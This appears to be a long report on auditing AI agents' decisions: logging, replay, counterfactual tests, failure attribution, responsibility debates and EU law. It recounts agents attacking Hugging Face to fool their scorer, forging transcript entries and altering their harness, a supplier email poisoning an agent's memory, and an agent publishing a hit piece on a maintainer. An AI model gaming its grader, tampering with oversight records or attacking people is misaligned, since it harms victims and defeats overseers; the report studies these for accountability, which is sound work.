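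Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry with its own key, which it derives from a batch key that is itself derived from one master secret. The company can therefore give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand, but erasing an entry is harder. If the company deletes only that entry's key, it can compute the key again from the batch key, so Bindschaedler and colleagues require it to destroy or replace the batch key as well. By the same reasoning, the company could recompute the batch key from the master secret. Erasing one entry for good would therefore mean re-encrypting everything the company wants to keep and then replacing the master secret too. The researchers do not claim that their method satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does may depend on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveal.

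A hash left in the chain can reveal the erased text if that text is easy to guess. A four-digit door code, for example, has only 10,000 possibilities, so anyone who has its hash can try them all in an instant. Shah and Kathrotia propose keyed hashes for identifiers, so that nobody can test guesses without a secret key. Another method is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it, then delete the string along with the text.

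Erasure can also remove evidence that the audit needs. Suppose the salesperson who wrote to the purchasing agent asks for her data to be erased, and the company deletes the email. The chain would still show that the agent read a message from a supplier and based a note on it, but the sentence about orders under 10,000 euros would be gone. The harness could avoid this by encrypting her name and address separately from the commercial content. It would have to separate them when it stores the email, and because emails have no fixed format, it would probably need a model to do this, which would make some mistakes.

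An expiry date is simpler to apply, but records can expire while an agent's memory still depends on them. With a limit of 30 days, the company would have deleted the record of the email almost two weeks before the agent placed the order that relied on it. Log records therefore need the same protection that Shah and Kathrotia give session turns, which the harness keeps as long as a memory entry depends on them.

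## Working out why a past decision was made

The company wants to know why its purchasing agent ordered paper for 8,400 euros based on one quotation. If the harness kept all the records described so far, the auditor can trace the order back to the supplier's email.

### From the order back to the email

The action record lists the time of the order, the supplier, the amount, the single quotation on file and the entry "waiver: none". The auditor can compare it with the purchasing rules in force that day and establish that the order broke them. The supplier's invoice would also prove that somebody ordered the paper, but not that the agent did. Without the waiver field, the auditor could not rule out that a manager had allowed the order.

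The planning log shows that the agent's forecast favoured ordering immediately and that this option passed a policy check because "small orders are exempt". Without this log, the auditor could not tell whether the agent had believed the order was exempt or had never considered the rule.

In the context-assembly record, one hash matches the company's instruction file, which contains the two-quotation rule, and another matches a memory entry that reads "Orders under 10,000 euros need no second quotation." The model therefore received both the rule and the false exception. Without this record, the auditor would have to consider other explanations, such as a new harness release that had stopped loading the instruction file. The retrieval log also shows that the entry ranked first and that no other candidate contradicted it, which a list of only the retrieved entries could not show.

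According to the memory-write record, the memory program created the entry on the day the email arrived, from a single tool result and without an authority label. This record matters most for the company's defence, because an auditor who had only the entry's text might conclude that a manager had entered a real exception.

The observation record identifies the tool result as an email and gives the sender's address and a hash of the text. The stored text contains the false claim. Without the stored text, the auditor would know that the entry came from an email, but not whether the supplier made the claim or the model misread the email. The company's mail server should hold a second copy for comparison. No record in the harness can show whether the supplier made an honest mistake or hoped to avoid competition.

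These records show how the claim reached the model. But paper was running out and the forecast favoured ordering at once, so the agent might have ordered even without the claim.

### Replaying the record and rerunning the model

"Replay" can mean two different procedures. In the first, a program steps through the run again and supplies the recorded output wherever the harness originally called the model or a tool. Neither is called again, so the result is the same every time and no second order goes out. An auditor can use this to see exactly what happened, and the company can run a new policy check over the old run to see whether it would have blocked the order.

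Recorded outputs do not show what the model would have done with a different input. To find out, the auditor has to change the input in the saved context and run the model again, with a simulation in place of the ordering tool. If the new run departs from the old one, the recorded tool results may no longer fit. For example, if the agent now asks another supplier for a quotation, the log contains no reply, and someone has to make one up. The simplest test therefore reruns only the decision, up to the first tool call, and counts how often the model orders and how often it asks.

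Rerunning also requires the same model, settings and server state. If the supplier has retired the model, the auditor can still replay the record but can only guess at the reasons, because a newer model may respond quite differently to the same note.

### Why the same input can give a different answer

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so identical inputs should produce identical texts, but in practice they often don't.

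When an auditor reruns the same request and gets a different output, the usual cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of the terms. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server typically processes requests from several users together, and the size of this batch can change how it divides up the calculations and the order in which it adds the results. The auditor's request may share a batch with three others in one run and thirty in the next.

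The differences are tiny and usually harmless. But if the model gives "order" a probability of 40.01% and "ask" 39.99%, a rounding difference can make "ask" the more likely. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the rest of the text may also differ. Different hardware or a new version of the server software can have the same effect.

A company that runs its own model can avoid rounding differences by processing each request alone, on the same hardware and software, or by using calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Both methods slow the server. Fixing the random seed makes random choices repeatable at higher temperatures but does not prevent rounding differences. A company that uses a supplier's model generally cannot control the batches, so it should save every output as the model produces it.

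Repeating a run exactly helps the auditor check that the input was rebuilt correctly. But if the model orders paper in every identical rerun, the auditor still doesn't know whether ordering was much more probable than the alternatives or only a fraction of a percent more probable. Repeated runs at the agent's original temperature are more informative because they let the auditor estimate how probable the order was.

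### Taking the note away

To find out whether the note mattered, the auditor can run the decision many times with it and many times without it:

effect = P(order on one quotation, with the note) − P(order on one quotation, without the note)

Suppose the model places an order based on one quotation in 83 of 100 runs with the note and in 4 of 100 without it. The effect is 83 − 4 = 79 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.04 × 0.96/100), or about 0.042, so the 95% confidence interval is 71 to 87 points.

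These figures give a fairly strong answer to the company's question about one past order. At most 4 of the 83 orders placed with the note would also have been placed without it, so at least 79, about 95%, depended on the note. The real order very probably did too, though nobody can prove this for a single case.

The auditor can remove the note from the store before the search or from the finished context. Removing it from the store lets the eleventh entry move up into the context, so the test measures the effect of having had the note in memory. Removing it from the finished context measures the effect of reading it. In that case it is best to replace the note with neutral text of the same length, because a shorter input can itself change the answer. A third version of the test restores the missing source, so that the note reads "The supplier wrote that orders under 10,000 euros need no second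 quotation." If far fewer orders follow, the loss of the source during consolidation was part of the cause.

Tests of this kind are still rare, even where they would be easy. *TraceCompiler* (2026) describes a program that uses agent logs to work out which earlier step supplied the access token used in a later one. The logs hide the tokens, so the program infers the links by a rule, and the reference answers for checking that rule also rest on an assumption. The paper's proposed remedy, which it calls its clearest next step, is to replay each step with its token withheld or swapped and see whether the simulator accepts it.

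### When two entries state the same rule

Removing one entry at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose the memory program also copied the false exception into a weekly summary, and the search returned both the note and the summary. The middle column of the table gives invented results for this case. The last column gives invented results for a case in which the order depended on two unrelated entries. The supplier's note made the order look permitted, and an old note about how slowly the other supplier replies made it look cheaper.

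| Entries in the context | Both entries state the exception | Each entry supplies half the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 orders in 100 runs | 80 orders in 100 runs |
| Only the supplier's note | 80 | 4 |
| Only the other entry | 80 | 4 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |

In the middle column, removing either entry alone changes nothing, but removing both cuts the orders by 76. An auditor who removed only one entry at a time would conclude that neither had any influence. In the last column, removing either entry alone cuts the orders by 76, so the two effects add up to 152, twice the total effect.

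Shapley values avoid both problems. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. Applied to memory, the method adds the entries to the context one by one, measures how much each raises the probability of the order, and averages the results over every possible sequence. In the middle column, whichever entry comes first raises the number of orders by 76 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 38. The shares always add up to the total effect.

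In the last column, whichever entry is added first adds nothing and the second adds 76, so each again averages 38. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but deleting the supplier's note would have prevented nearly all the orders in this case and none in the other. An auditor should therefore look at the results for each combination of entries as well as the Shapley values.

Exact values also take many runs to compute. With *n* entries there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, so at 100 runs per combination, ten entries require 102,400 runs, or about 5,000 dollars at five cents a run. Twenty entries require over a hundred million runs. Averaging over a random sample of sequences takes far fewer. Fifty sequences of twenty entries involve at most 952 combinations, and each combination needs fewer runs because the averaging also evens out chance differences.

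Using lineage records takes even less work. If they show that the note and the summary come from the same email, the auditor can remove the two together and run a single comparison. That comparison also comes closer to showing whether the email led to the order, which is what the company wants to know.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

To run a removal test, an auditor must already suspect a particular step. In a run with thousands of steps, the auditor may not know which one to suspect, and several research groups are trying to use models to find the faulty step from the log.

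*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the usual starting point. It introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The paper calls a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and the aim is to find the earliest one. Three experts spent 23 to 31 hours each labelling the logs and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. They read the logs to judge which correction would have helped, so their labels are opinions about what a rerun would show.

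The researchers then asked models to find the same steps. One method gave the model the whole log, another went through it step by step, and the third repeatedly asked which half of the log contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step. On logs from the one hand-built system, no method found more than 8.77% of the steps.

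*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reports much better results on the same logs. Its method first links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces their effects forwards and their sources backwards, and has a model compare the candidates. In one case, at step 12 an agent retrieved a table of films, at step 16 another agent left out a film when comparing two rankings, and step 19 gave the wrong total. The method identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the experts had.

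Across three models, DeFA found 48.9–52.7% of the exact steps and 68.5–72.3% of the responsible agents, while the strongest competing method found 39.1–43.5% of the steps. Some of the progress since 2025 probably comes from better models, because the old method of halving the log now finds 31.5–37.5% of the steps. The links between steps clearly matter too, because accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when the model that makes the final choice was given the same candidates without the links.

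The results are weaker on long logs, where help is most needed. In logs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found only 17.2% of the faulty steps, and an agent that works for a day can take far more steps than that. Figures are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro (76.3–80.3%), but its researchers planted the errors, and even a model that simply reads the whole log finds about 70% of them.

Two 2026 papers describe similar methods. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces information back from the final failure and treats endless repetition as a separate kind of fault. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has one model build a graph of the run and another search the graph, with access to the original log. These methods only read the record of a run. Deng and colleagues also mention REFLECT and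 CausalFlow, which change a step and observe the result, and so come closer to testing whether a step meets the definition of a decisive error.

None of this would have solved the purchasing case on its own. The paper arrived, so the task succeeded by the usual measure, and the auditor would have to define failure as breaking the rule. The earliest error that mattered was also in a different log, from six weeks before, so a method that reads only the order's log could at best blame the step where the agent relied on the exception. Automatic verdicts are therefore useful for choosing which steps to examine, but they are wrong too often to serve as findings.

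### When the logs are gone

An agent's text may end up in a report or an email without any log of how it was produced. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes building the evidence into the text, a method called implicit execution tracing. While an agent writes, the program slightly shifts the probabilities of its tokens in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys can later move a window along the text, score each stretch against each key, and mark where one agent's writing ends and another's begins.

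Nian, who also led the work on this method, and colleagues report tests with four to six agents. The method attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent and recovered the order of the agents' passages fairly accurately. When every agent identifier was removed, its accuracy at the level of whole agents fell to 21.5–24.5%, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, so this result is close to worthless unless the measure is stricter than a simple guess, as the other methods' scores suggest it is.

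The method recovers who wrote which passage, but not who sent messages to whom, which rules applied or whether anyone has altered a record. It works only if the agents' operator controls how the model picks tokens and has set up the keys beforehand. In the purchasing case, it might help show that the agent, rather than an employee, wrote the note, although one short sentence is very little text to score. It could not show that the claim came from an email.

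### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Both companies then had to work out what the agents had done, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. The case is an example of reconstructing agents' actions from a huge amount of evidence that nobody had prepared for an audit.

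Hugging Face worked from logs on a rented machine that the agents had used. It recovered about 17,600 actions over five days and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to its published timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company saying that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical because thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. Hugging Face tried commercial models for the analysis, but The Record reports that their usage policies blocked the work, so the company ran an open model on its own machines.

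These logs did not show whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team had seen relevant evidence in late May, when an agent was using an improvised message board, but that the people leading the response in July did not know of the board or what it meant.

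The richest evidence came from a message board where supposedly isolated agents left messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Many transcripts also had small gaps, often because the agents' machines had reset.

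To estimate how much the transcripts were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched them for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is a good way to check whether a log is complete, but it was possible only because two separate records of the same events had survived.

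The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts, and some found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. The investigators found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. These were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out a more skilful forgery that they had missed. Shah and Kathrotia's scheme assumes that the agent cannot modify the harness, but in this incident some agents replaced part of the system that ran their tool calls.

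METR's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI and far more text than three people could read. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credits. These agents missed a large part of the data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a clearly deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. The same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose. They checked what they could by hand, and say they are less confident in their findings than they would be for a simpler incident.

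The accounts agree much more on what the agents did than on why. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their tests, and the only customer data they reached were data sets containing such solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Written reasoning can misstate the real cause, but other evidence supports METR's conclusion. Many of the agents believed that their tasks were impossible, and most of the messages in the day and a half before the attack were about deceiving the scorer. METR's explanation is more likely, and someone with only the log of actions could hardly have reached it.

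The investigators could not rerun the agents to test an explanation. An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, drove about 95% of those involved, and after the incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. The transcripts are a poor substitute for a removal test. For example, measuring how much the message board contributed would require comparing agents that found it with agents that did not. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, or about 58%, but OpenAI assembled the larger set of transcripts by searching for the board's name, so that set contains no agents that never found it. Agents with impossible tasks were also more likely to find the board, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the board with the effect of the impossible tasks.

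OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR did not see that report before publication and was not asked to confirm it, and OpenAI supplied all the transcripts METR read. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI says it encrypted the research model, so such runs may still be possible.

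## Who can be held responsible

An audit can trace the 8,400-euro order to one sentence in a supplier's email without settling who is responsible for the order, partly because people use "responsible" to mean four different things.

The broadest kind of responsibility is causal. The salesperson who wrote the email, the developers of the memory program that dropped its source, the staff who set up the agent and the colleague who asked for paper all helped to cause the order. Blame is narrower, because it requires that someone did wrong and could have known better. Nobody would blame the colleague who asked for paper. A person can also owe an explanation without being to blame. The head of purchasing has to tell the finance director what happened, even if she had never heard of the supplier's exemption. Responsibility can also mean having to pay. The company will probably have to pay the invoice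 whoever was at fault, and it bears the loss if another supplier would have been cheaper.

### A gap where blame should be

The philosophical dispute over learning machines is mainly about blame. It goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly answer for some of the things such machines do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives.
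2. A machine that learns while in use takes its behaviour partly from its surroundings, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given case.
3. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it has more information than any person or works too fast.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

For a growing number of machine actions, holding anyone responsible would be unjust, which Matthias calls the responsibility gap. With ordinary products, the instructions determine who is responsible. If someone burns down a house with a candle, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

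Matthias gives the example of a rover on Mars that films the ground it crosses and stores each image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. It uses these memories to choose its route and one day falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on facts it had collected after landing.

An agent that writes its own memory is much like this rover, so it strengthens the second premise. The purchasing agent passed its trials with an empty memory, and then an email that its makers never saw changed its behaviour. But a written memory also restores some of the control that Matthias thought was lost. He worried mainly about neural networks, whose contents nobody could read, and contrasted them with older programs that stored facts as explicit symbols, which people could inspect and correct. The model inside the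 purchasing agent is a neural network, but the supplier's note is a sentence in plain English, which staff could have found and deleted on any day in those six weeks.

The third premise also depends on the case. Matthias mentions a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places where no pathologist is available to check its work. But a company that buys paper can easily have somebody count the quotations.

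### Four replies

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* lists Matthias and Robert Sparrow as the main defenders of the responsibility gap. Sparrow made an argument similar to Matthias's, but about autonomous weapons. Their critics disagree in quite different ways.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that there is a problem but divide it into four. The first, which Matthias described, is a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves the blame. The second is a gap in moral accountability, where people cannot explain to those affected why they acted as they did. The third is a gap in public accountability, where officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. The fourth is a gap in active responsibility, where the people who build and use a system do not know what they should do to prevent harm, or lack the means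 or motive to do it. These gaps need different remedies. The audit records described earlier could help a lot with the two accountability gaps, because they let the company explain the order, but they do little to show that anyone deserves blame.

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap. In his view, holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can include machines, since people can object to what a machine did, correct it, restrict it or stop using it. This describes quite well what companies do after an incident. But restricting a program is more like repairing a lift than blaming a person, and it doesn't provide an admission of fault to someone who wants one.

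Peter Königs asked in 2022 when responsibility gaps arise and why anyone should worry about them. He thinks the feared consequences are less serious than they look. This is persuasive when the harm is financial, because insurance, or a rule that the owner pays, can compensate the victim without anyone being found guilty. Matthias himself says that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost through taxes and insurance. Königs's doubt is less convincing for serious crimes, where John Danaher has described a "retribution gap" in which people want to punish someone but find no suitable person.

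Others place the blame on the decision to deploy an unpredictable system. Suppose the company's tests show that the agent breaks the quotation rule in 1% of orders, and the agent places 500 orders a year. Nobody can predict which orders will break the rule, but the company can expect about five. A manager who accepts this can be blamed if the decision was a bad one. People already judge drunk drivers this way, even though the drivers don't know beforehand whom they will hit.

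Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling learning lifts without properly warning of the dangers. In another, he rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best guarantees nothing about a particular lift. The disagreement is mainly about whether people must foresee the specific act to be responsible, or only the kind of risk. Learning machines do create a gap under the first standard, but the second closes most of it. The second is closer to how people judge each other's carelessness, so the reply succeeds in most cases. It fails when a company tested carefully, read the agent's memory regularly and still met a failure that nobody had thought of. That company did nothing wrong, and the failure is much like an ordinary accident.

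### The person standing nearest

After a failure, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technical system and the firms behind it.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who mostly monitored the aircraft, suddenly had to fly it by hand. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them with little practice at doing so.

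A manager who approved the 8,400-euro order on a screen that did not mention the missing quotation would be in the same position, because the log would show the manager's name and when they clicked to approve. Nian and colleagues describe the usual chain of responsibility as running from a user through an agent, a skill and a tool to an outside service, sometimes with a human approval along the way. They propose measuring the share of actions for which the log preserves the whole chain. If the log preserves only part of it, investigators will tend to blame the people it names.

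The term "crumple zone" can also serve as an excuse, since some people in that position really were careless. Responsibility depends partly on whether the person had the information, time and power to act differently.

### A theorem about dividing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved that the gap exists under certain conditions. They treat people and artificial agents as members of one network, with an arrow from one member to another if its output can affect what the other knows or does. The theorem applies only if the network contains a mixed cycle, a loop of arrows that passes through at least one person and one artificial agent. A doctor and a diagnostic program form such a loop if the doctor's corrections change the program's next diagnosis. If officials review an AI system's drafts and no feedback reaches it in the same round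 of decisions, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the system is.

Tibebu and Shemtaga require any legitimate division of responsibility to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** a member can have a share of the responsibility for a type of outcome only if its action affects the probability of that outcome.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given the member's action and what it knew at the time.
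- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member's share must reach a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** all the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem also requires a measure called compound autonomy, which is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something its supervisor would not have approved. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the information in the agent's beliefs that the supervisor does not share. If the two numbers are 0.9 and 0.8, the agent's compound autonomy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In the paper, Λ̂ is the lowest compound autonomy of any artificial agent in a mixed cycle.

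The proof considers an outcome that only the members of the smallest mixed cycle can affect. By Attributability, nobody else can have a share. The members' forecasts all depend on an agent whose behaviour they can only partly predict, and the paper argues that none of them can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ̂. By the Foreseeability Bound, that is also the largest share any member can have. If the cycle has |C<sub>min</sub>| members, people and artificial agents together, their shares can add up to at most

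|C<sub>min</sub>| × (1 − Λ̂)

Completeness requires a total of 1, so a legitimate division is impossible whenever

Λ̂ > 1 − 1/|C<sub>min</sub>|

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity. The table shows the threshold for three cycle sizes and what happens at each when Λ̂ is 0.7.

| Members in the smallest mixed cycle | Threshold | Largest possible total at Λ̂ = 0.7 | Responsibility left over |
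|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | None |

Larger cycles therefore tolerate more autonomy, although the paper mistakenly states the opposite in one sentence. Oddly, routing messages between a manager and an agent through a clerk would turn a cycle of two into a cycle of three, which could make a legitimate division of responsibility possible simply because one more member can take a share.

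The paper analyzes some hypothetical systems. In a hospital, a diagnostic model, a treatment recommender and a doctor form a cycle with a Λ̂ of 0.175, far below the threshold. A trading system has a Λ̂ of 0.621, just under 0.667, and a moderate rise in its agents' autonomy to 0.700 leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The algebra in the last step is correct, so the result depends on the assumptions. The most doubtful one treats foreseeability as the probability of the outcome. Suppose a lorry driver speeds on an icy road, knowing there is a 1% chance of killing someone, and then kills someone. The Foreseeability Bound would limit the driver's share to 1%, so Completeness would fail even though no AI was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that legitimate divisions always exist below the threshold, but they exclude such cases by assuming that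 the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is usually false for rare accidents.

Common outcomes cause the opposite problem. A manager who knows that the agent breaks the quotation rule in 60% of orders can foresee a breach with a probability of 0.6 without knowing anything about the agent's beliefs. An appendix to the paper includes this base rate in deriving the limit for a single pair of members, but the final limit of 1 − Λ̂ leaves it out. If the base rate were restored, the limit on each of two members' shares would be at least 0.6, and the contradiction would disappear.

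The proof also assumes that nobody outside the cycle affects the outcome. The supplier and the purchasing agent form a cycle of two, because the supplier's email changed the agent's memory and the agent's order went to the supplier. The staff who deployed the agent are outside this cycle, so the proof assigns them no share of responsibility, even though they chose the agent's tools and decided how closely to watch it. Anyone who thinks that deployment is the culpable act will reject the assumption, and the theorem does not justify it.

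Another difficulty is that the theorem lets software carry responsibility. In a cycle of one manager and one agent with a Λ̂ of 0.4, a legitimate division of responsibility exists, but the manager can carry at most 60% and the program must carry the rest. For readers who think a program cannot be to blame, the gap opens well below the threshold.

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their results on 3,000 randomly generated networks. Some responsibility was left over in every network above the threshold and in none below it. But the program calculated the leftover with the formula used in the proof, which gives a positive number exactly when Λ̂ is above the threshold, so the test could have revealed a programming error but not a false assumption. The researchers say that the test confirms only internal consistency, and that the next step is to estimate autonomy in real systems.

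They also conclude that adding transparency or auditing cannot restore legitimacy while autonomy stays above the threshold. This is partly true by definition, because anything that tells the supervisor more about what the agent believes lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy. Although an audit cannot change what people could have foreseen before the order, it does change what they can foresee about the next one.

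Shared liability falls outside the theorem. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each of three firms liable for the whole of a 9,000-euro loss. The victim can recover the full sum from any of them but only once, and the firm that pays may be able to claim part of it back from the others. The three firms' liability adds up to 300%, while the theorem covers only individual shares that add up to 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge this doctrine as a precedent for what they think should replace individual shares, but leave the details to a later paper. They also note that the impossibility no longer holds if a whole group's causal contribution is enough. The theorem therefore does little to settle who must pay or explain. As an argument about blame, it restates Matthias's demand for specific foresight in mathematical form without adding a reason to accept it.

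### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and linked to it in its reply (Willison, 2026). The post accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in new code and had set this task aside for beginners. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

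The agent ran on OpenClaw, which keeps an agent's personality in a text file that both its owner and the agent can edit. Nobody claimed the agent until mid-February, when its operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh's later post in the AI Incident Database, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reproduces the operator's message and the personality file. The file described the agent as a programming "God" and instructed it not to back down when it was right. It contained no instruction to harm anyone and no elaborate tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

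The operator says they usually told the agent to answer comments without asking, and that they did not order the attack or read it beforehand. When the agent reported the criticism, they told it only to act more professionally. According to one sentence of the published message, the operator did tell the agent what to say, but that sentence is probably missing a "not".

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was posing as an agent at 5%. The agent made its original request, the attack and a later apology within 59 hours of continuous activity, and it produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them. The operator's message has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe from the agent's posts, which suggests separate writers. This evidence is sensible,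 but the percentages are Shambaugh's own judgement, and he was the target of the attack.

Even if the agent did act alone, either the operator or the agent itself could have made its personality file combative. The operator does not know when the line about not backing down entered the file. Self-editing comes closest to Matthias's gap, because nobody would have chosen the personality that led to the attack. Yet the operator had given the agent a blog, told it to answer people without asking first, and left it running for six days after the attack. Although they could hardly have predicted this particular post, they could have foreseen that an abrasive agent publishing unread text about real people might harm one of them, so the argument from deployment is strong here. If the operator directed the attack, they are much more to blame and there is no gap.

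The theorem cannot be applied here because its measure requires comparing the agent's beliefs with its supervisor's, and nobody has the records to do that. Elish's pattern does not fit either, because the person nearest to the agent took no blame under their own name.

In these reports, nobody else identified the operator. The agent's public account showed what it had done and when, but not who owned it. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything it did. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them, because he did not want a witch hunt. An anonymous operator can choose how much to explain, and this one did not explain the six days. A victim who wanted compensation would not know whom to ask.

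The news site Ars Technica covered the story in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. In this case, by contrast, he knew at once which publisher to ask for a correction, and the site withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, to preserve the agent's account as a public record. The account has since been inactive. The messages between operator and agent, and any earlier versions of the personality file, would show much more about who was to blame, but only the operator is likely to have them, if they still exist.

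## What the law requires when an agent keeps changing

Product law usually assumes that a product stays the same. A manufacturer tests a lift, somebody certifies it, and ten years later it is the same lift apart from wear and repairs. The purchasing agent changed within weeks without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Where the law deals with such changes, the outcome mostly depends on whether the provider foresaw them and who controlled the system at the time.

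### Which agents the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI in products that need outside safety certification, such as many medical devices (Annex I), and systems used for listed purposes in eight areas, among them employment, education and law enforcement (Annex III). Ordering paper is not on the list, so these duties would not apply to the purchasing agent. They would apply if the company also used the agent to rank job applicants.

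The high-risk duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. High-risk systems launched before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

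A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law) in the original Act equates a significant design change with a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that legally makes an existing system a new one. The meaning of that term therefore determines whether the rules apply to an older agent and whether an agent that has passed its assessment needs another.

### When a change makes a new system

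Under the AI Act's current definition, a change after launch is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the high-risk requirements. Second, the change either affects compliance with those requirements, which cover matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system (law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

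A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, as Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre, as part of a series that received support or input from CERRE members, including Apple and Microsoft. EU guidance on product rules does not require the provider to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

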